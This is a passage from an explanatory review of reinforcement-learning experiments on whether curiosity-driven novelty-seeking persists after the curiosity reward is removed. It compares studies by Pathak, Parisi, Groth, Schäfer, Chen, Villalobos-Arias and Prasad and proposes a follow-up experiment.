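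Prasad gave the avoidant agents that evidence by penalizing them for using the safe route and gradually reducing the penalty to zero. Offering a reward for reaching the avoided route did not work, because the agents never went there to collect it. After the penalty training, in the original world without any penalty, agents that had avoided the lava chose the corridor 93% of the time, and those that had avoided the shock took the short route 90% of the time.

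Novelty-seeking mostly resembles drug-seeking in this respect. When the parcel agent seeks out a new room after its curiosity reward is removed, it finds that the room no longer brings that reward. But an agent that nearly always takes new doors rarely takes familiar ones, so it may not notice if a familiar corridor has become the best way to deliver parcels, especially if its wandering still produces an occasional delivery. It would then be like the agents that kept taking the near reward.

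The programmers could copy Prasad's remedy and penalize the agent for opening new doors until it has rediscovered the familiar routes. However, as described earlier, the penalty could leave the agent's learned value for novelty intact, and that value could lead it to open new doors again once the penalty ends. Prasad's agents had a good reason to keep to the corridor, since it led to a much larger reward.

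Curiosity can also train avoidance. Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent learned to dodge and kill enemies, although the game gave it no reward for doing so. They suggest that dying cut the agent off from new parts of the game, so staying alive kept the curiosity reward coming. If programmers removed that reward, an agent that still dodged every enemy would rarely die, so it would rarely discover that dying no longer reduced its reward. An agent that chose actions by their estimated value might stop dodging anyway, because its estimate of the value of staying alive would gradually fall. An agent that acted directly on a learned policy might keep protecting itself even after it lost interest in novelty.

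### How far Prasad's result carries over

In Prasad's worlds, the agents that recovered could earn a reward by leaving the drug tile and going to the goal. The parcel agent may have no such alternative if new and familiar rooms are equally useless. In that case, the policy-gradient result described earlier implies that its preference could remain unchanged. Prasad also used an entropy bonus, which pushes an agent towards choosing evenly between options when its preference is unrewarded, and this may have helped the agents leave the tile.

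The agents that had been penalised for every step forward may have been drifting towards random movement rather than relearning the route to the goal. After Prasad removed the penalty, steps forward made up 20% of their actions, with little variation between runs. An agent choosing at random among three actions would step forward 33% of the time.

The avoidance may also have been less persistent than it looks. Agents of the same design that never had the penalty chose the richer goal only 53% of the time. If each agent settles on one route, and 47% of agents without the penalty settle on the safe one, then at least four out of five would settle on the safe route by chance about 15% of the time. The charge on the safe route evidently did more than undo the penalty, because it made agents choose the richer goal much more often than agents that never had the penalty.

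Five runs in a tiny world provide little evidence about general AI. Prasad worked alone, and the main text and supplement give different numbers of runs for a later 3D experiment. The tests after the reward was removed also took place in the worlds where the agents had trained, so they can't show whether drug-seeking would return elsewhere, as lever pressing did in rats.

Prasad never removed a curiosity reward, so the experiment did not test how agents behave afterwards. Some agents had such a reward as a control, to check that extra reward alone didn't produce the disorders. The reward was *random network distillation* (RND), which trains one network to match the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and rewards the agent for observations where the match is poor. In a small maze with lava, agents with this reward explored their way into the lava and reached the goal only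 6% of the time, compared with 100% for agents without it.

### Curious agents with learning switched off

Pathak and colleagues came closer when they ran a curiosity-trained Mario agent on unfamiliar levels without further learning. The agent did well on the third level, as described earlier, but on the second it covered an average distance of only 32, compared with 711 on the first level, where it had trained. The second level is set at night, while the first and third are set in daylight. When the team let the agent learn on the second level with curiosity still on, its average rose to 466, slightly more than that of an agent trained for longer on that level alone. Testing the frozen agent only on the second level would have suggested that almost nothing had lasted.

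Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, set out to make learned exploration last. They first trained agents across several environments without any task, using a curiosity reward of

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts how often the agent has reached the new state and N(c) counts how often it has seen the same change in its surroundings. Walking down a corridor produces common changes, while picking up a key or opening a locked door produces rare ones, so these earn more.

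Because the counts keep rising, the reward would sink towards zero without a correction, and any behaviour would then be as good as any other. The team therefore reset the counts at random moments. Resetting them at the start of every episode would have taught the agent a bias. Suppose it starts in room A and can go either to B, which connects both ways with C, or to D, which is a dead end. If every episode begins with fresh counts, B and C together always offer more novelty than D, so the agent learns never to visit D. With random resets, it sometimes starts an episode with visits to B and C already counted, which makes D more rewarding.

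After training agents on three grid worlds, the researchers ran them for 100 episodes in each of ten worlds, seven of them new, with no reward and no learning. The agents picked up, dropped and opened more things than agents trained with any other curiosity reward, and reached the goal in some episodes in every world. In another experiment, the team trained agents in one simulated apartment and ran them in seven others, where they covered more than twice as many locations as agents trained with the other rewards.

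The grid-world result might reflect a preference for keys and doors rather than for novelty. Parisi and colleagues intended something like this, noting that people still want to press a doorbell after pressing hundreds of them. The parcel agent's routine of trying every door handle would also produce many interactions. The apartments provide better evidence of general exploration because the agents there could only turn and move forward. But an agent might cover an apartment well because it has learned an efficient way to move through rooms, without recognising which ones it has visited.

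Agents trained with three other curiosity rewards, including RND and one based on forecasting errors, did almost as badly as a random agent in the grid worlds. A simpler count bonus worked well mainly in worlds where the agents had trained. The team explains that the grid worlds are simple and predictable, so the forecasting models became accurate and stopped producing reward before the agents had learned to explore. A curiosity reward that runs out this early may leave little novelty-seeking to persist. In a richer world, the same reward could keep training the agent for much longer.

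Learning was off in all these tests, so the agents could not have unlearned anything. The tests show that curiosity training can produce exploration that continues without a reward and carries over to new places. They don't show how the agents would have behaved if they had kept learning after the curiosity reward was removed.

### What task training does to learned exploration

To test whether novelty-seeking persists, researchers would have to let a curiosity-trained agent keep learning from task reward alone. Pathak and colleagues may have done this in the video game Doom. They trained an agent with curiosity on one map, then had it learn to find a vest on another map with different wall textures. It learned faster and reached a higher score than an agent that started from scratch with both rewards. However, it is unclear from the paper whether the curiosity reward stayed on during the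 second stage. The team also measured only how well the agent found the vest, so the higher score could mean that the agent still explored or that it had learned to walk down corridors without getting stuck.

Parisi and colleagues removed the curiosity reward for the second stage but froze the learned exploration. Their agent chose actions by adding a frozen score from curiosity training to a second score, which started at random and was trained on task reward.

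Suppose the frozen score makes the parcel agent 80% likely to try a new door. Under the softmax formula, the frozen score is then about 1.39 higher for new doors than for familiar ones. If both kinds of door bring the same task reward, that reward doesn't train the trainable score to favour either, and the agent keeps its preference permanently. If familiar doors bring more reward, the trainable score must favour them by about 1.39 to make the two choices equally likely, and by about 5.98 to reduce the chance of trying a new door to 1%. The team writes that the trainable score slowly overtakes the frozen one as the agent finds task rewards.

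They suggest multiplying the frozen score by a number that shrinks over time, in case exploring interferes with a task. Halving the score would reduce the parcel agent's preference from 80% to 67%, and setting it to zero would remove the preference. This resembles Byrnes's proposal for separate value estimates, except that it changes the policy and those estimates would not. Programmers would have to keep training the agent as they turned the score down. If the trainable score had learned to cancel the frozen one, removing the frozen score in one step would leave the agent choosing new doors only 20% of the time.

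The retained exploration was also easy to disrupt. In one grid world, a long chain of rooms, frozen agents sometimes reached the goal by exploring. When the researchers added the trainable score and began task training, no agent learned to solve that world. They attribute this to the score's random initial values, which were unrelated to novelty and interfered with the long sequence of correct choices needed to reach the goal.

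### Behaviours that overwrite one another

A network can also lose a behaviour without learning that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. *Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when training on new material changes weights that an older ability depends on. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) observed something similar in simulated robots that had only a curiosity reward, based on errors in predicting the effects of their actions.

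One robot, an arm with two cubes, began by pushing the cubes around. After about 15,000 episodes it came to prefer the red cube, and by 25,000 it could lift a cube reliably. It was carrying cubes out of the work area at about 40,000 episodes and balancing them on their edges and corners at 70,000. After 80,000 it began moving both at once. A humanoid robot similarly went from balancing to walking, sitting down and leaping backwards.

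Each behaviour became less rewarding as the robot learned to predict its results, and training moved on to another. Some behaviours later returned. After about 70,000 episodes, for example, the humanoid went back to balancing on one leg, now with bent knees or an outstretched leg. So curiosity doesn't necessarily leave an agent attached to the particular things it once found interesting. It is harder to tell whether the robots' general interest in the unpredictable would have lasted without the reward, because the team kept rewarding it throughout.

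That also limits what the experiment implies about deletion. The curiosity reward itself pushed the robots from one behaviour to the next. If programmers set it to zero, that push stops, and the robot's final behaviour might persist longer than any earlier one. Only training on something else would then overwrite it.

Groth and colleagues write that a policy trained first on curiosity and then on a task might keep a bias towards exploration as a side effect, or the later training might completely overwrite the earlier behaviour. They didn't measure either outcome. To avoid overwriting, they saved a copy of the robot's policy every 100 episodes and gave five of these copies to a new policy that was learning to lift the red cube. The copies were frozen, so they kept their skills while the new policy trained. Copies from between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes helped about as much as a set of extra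 rewards that engineers had designed for the purpose.

The parcel agent could lose its interest in new rooms through forgetting, even if it never encounters anything new. During a month of deliveries through familiar corridors, each update might alter weights that this interest also depends on. Keeping the agent away from new things preserves the learned value only if other training leaves those weights alone. But programmers can't count on forgetting to remove novelty-seeking, because the updates don't target that behaviour and could just as easily damage the agent's record of which rooms it has visited.

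### Agents that never received the curiosity reward

Some designs try to get the benefit of a curiosity reward without letting it influence the agent that does the final task. These are useful comparisons, but they don't test whether novelty-seeking persists after the reward is removed, because that agent was never trained with it.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) trained two policies side by side in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*. An explorer gathered experience and received both the task reward and a curiosity reward. A task policy learned from the same experience but received only the task reward. The task policy is close to the comparison agent proposed earlier, which learns from a recording with the curiosity rewards removed.

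The results were mixed. In one task, the agent moves down a grid, choosing left or right at each row, and earns a reward only in the far corner. On a 20 × 20 grid, random choices have less than one chance in 500,000 of reaching it. A standard agent with a count bonus averaged 0.95 over training, where a perfect score is 0.99. The separate task policy averaged 0.42 with the same learning method and 0.87 with another. In a hallway where the agent had to stop at a goal ten squares away instead of exploring the ten squares beyond it, the separate policy averaged 0.78 and the standard agent 0.55. Being free of the curiosity reward apparently helped when exploring conflicted with the task.

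A policy that learns from another agent's experience learns from too many of the actions that agent favors. The team corrected for this by weighting each recorded action by the task policy's probability of taking it divided by the explorer's. If the task policy takes a familiar door 99% of the time and the explorer does so 20% of the time, each recorded visit to a familiar door counts about five times, and each visit to a new door hardly counts at all. When the two policies diverged, the weights became erratic, and some drops in performance seemed to coincide with this. A comparison agent trained on recordings may therefore behave oddly for reasons unrelated to curiosity, so programmers should first check that it can do the task.

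Schäfer and colleagues also varied how quickly the count bonus shrank by adding between 0.01 and 100 to a state's count at each visit. With an increment of 100, the bonus falls to a tenth after one visit. In the hallway, whether agents learned at all depended heavily on how quickly the bonus shrank. Byrnes worries about a larger sweep of this kind.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed a method that adjusts the balance during training. It also uses two policies, one that learns from both rewards and one that learns from task reward alone. The combined reward is

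(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward

When α is 0, the task and curiosity rewards count equally, and when α is 4, the task reward counts five times as much. If the policy with both rewards earns less task reward than the other policy, the method raises α. If it earns more, the method lowers α, which gives the curiosity reward more relative weight.

The team tested this in a small navigation task with a goal in one place and dots along a corridor elsewhere. The dots appeared in new positions in every episode, so they were always somewhat novel, and an agent with an ordinary curiosity reward wasted time on them. Under the new method, α fell until the agent began finding the goal, somewhere between 500,000 and a million frames, and then rose. The agent evidently learned to pass up some of the available novelty. But the method only makes curiosity relatively less important and never removes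 it, so an agent that still looked at a few dots would still receive some reward for it.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one that gradually scales the curiosity reward down on a fixed schedule. This simpler method is much closer to the switch that Byrnes proposes. However, they judged the agents by task reward. An agent can still seek novelty and score well if visiting new things barely lowers its task reward, as with the parcel agent and its grey cupboards.

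### Differences that curiosity training leaves behind

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, directly compared the behaviour of agents trained in grid mazes with and without curiosity rewards. They repeated the training ten times for each combination of maze and reward. They then ran the trained agents, without further learning, for 5,000 steps on each of ten versions of a maze and recorded where the agents spent their time.

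The team scored how differently two agents divided their time among a maze's squares, from 0 if the division was identical to 2 if they never used the same squares. Half the score is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. Agents trained with a count bonus scored between 0.40 and 0.62 against agents that had never had a curiosity reward, depending on the maze, which is 20% to 31% of their time. Agents trained with a reward for forecasting errors scored between 0.27 and 0.77.

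Some of this difference may have nothing to do with curiosity. Two agents trained in the same way from different random starting points would also take somewhat different routes. In two of the four mazes, two of the ten agents without a curiosity reward never learned the task properly, which could make the average gap larger. Spending time on different squares also isn't necessarily seeking novelty. In one maze, agents trained with the count bonus often approached a key from the left although this took an extra step, which looks more like an accidental habit.

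The researchers also adjusted the curiosity rewards by a method that, in theory, leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. In five of the twelve combinations of reward and maze, the adjustment made agents behave more like those that had never been curious, and in the other seven it made them behave less like them. A guarantee about the best policy doesn't determine which policy an agent learns. Several routes can be equally good, and a temporary reward may influence which one the agent settles on. After that reward is gone, the task reward gives the agent no reason to switch routes.

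Developers can measure what a bonus for novel answers contributes to a language model by training one model with the bonus and another without it. To find out whether the bonus's effects persist after it is removed, they have to train a model with the bonus, then continue training the same model without it.

### Which experiments measured novelty-seeking afterwards

Pathak et al. and Parisi et al. measured how curiosity-trained agents explored without a curiosity reward and with learning turned off. Prasad let learning continue after removing a reward, but studied other behaviour. No experiment in the table measured novelty-seeking in an agent whose whole policy kept learning after its curiosity reward was deleted.

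| Experiment | Curiosity reward during the measurement | Was the agent learning? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, Mario run without training | None acting | No | Distance covered |
| Pathak and colleagues, Doom with task reward | Unclear | Yes | Finding the vest |
| Parisi and colleagues, new worlds without a task | None acting | No | Interactions and area covered |
| Parisi and colleagues, task training | Removed | Yes, except the frozen score | Task reward |
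| Groth and colleagues, robots at play | On | Yes | Reaching, lifting and walking |
| Schäfer and colleagues, task policy | Never given | Yes | Task reward |
| Chen and colleagues, adjustable balance | On, with less relative weight | Yes | Task reward |
| Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, finished agents | None acting | No | Time on each square |
| Prasad, distortion removed | Never given | Yes | Drug-seeking, checking, avoidance and others |

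Researchers could run the missing experiment mostly with existing methods. They could train an agent with the curiosity reward of Parisi and colleagues, remove that reward, and let task reward change the whole policy instead of freezing part of it. After every hundred new rooms of task training, they could freeze a copy of the agent and measure how much of an unfamiliar apartment it explores. They would compare it with an agent that had the same task training but never received the curiosity reward. If the first agent explored more at the start and the gap later closed, the number of rooms before it closed would measure how long the learned novelty-seeking lasted.
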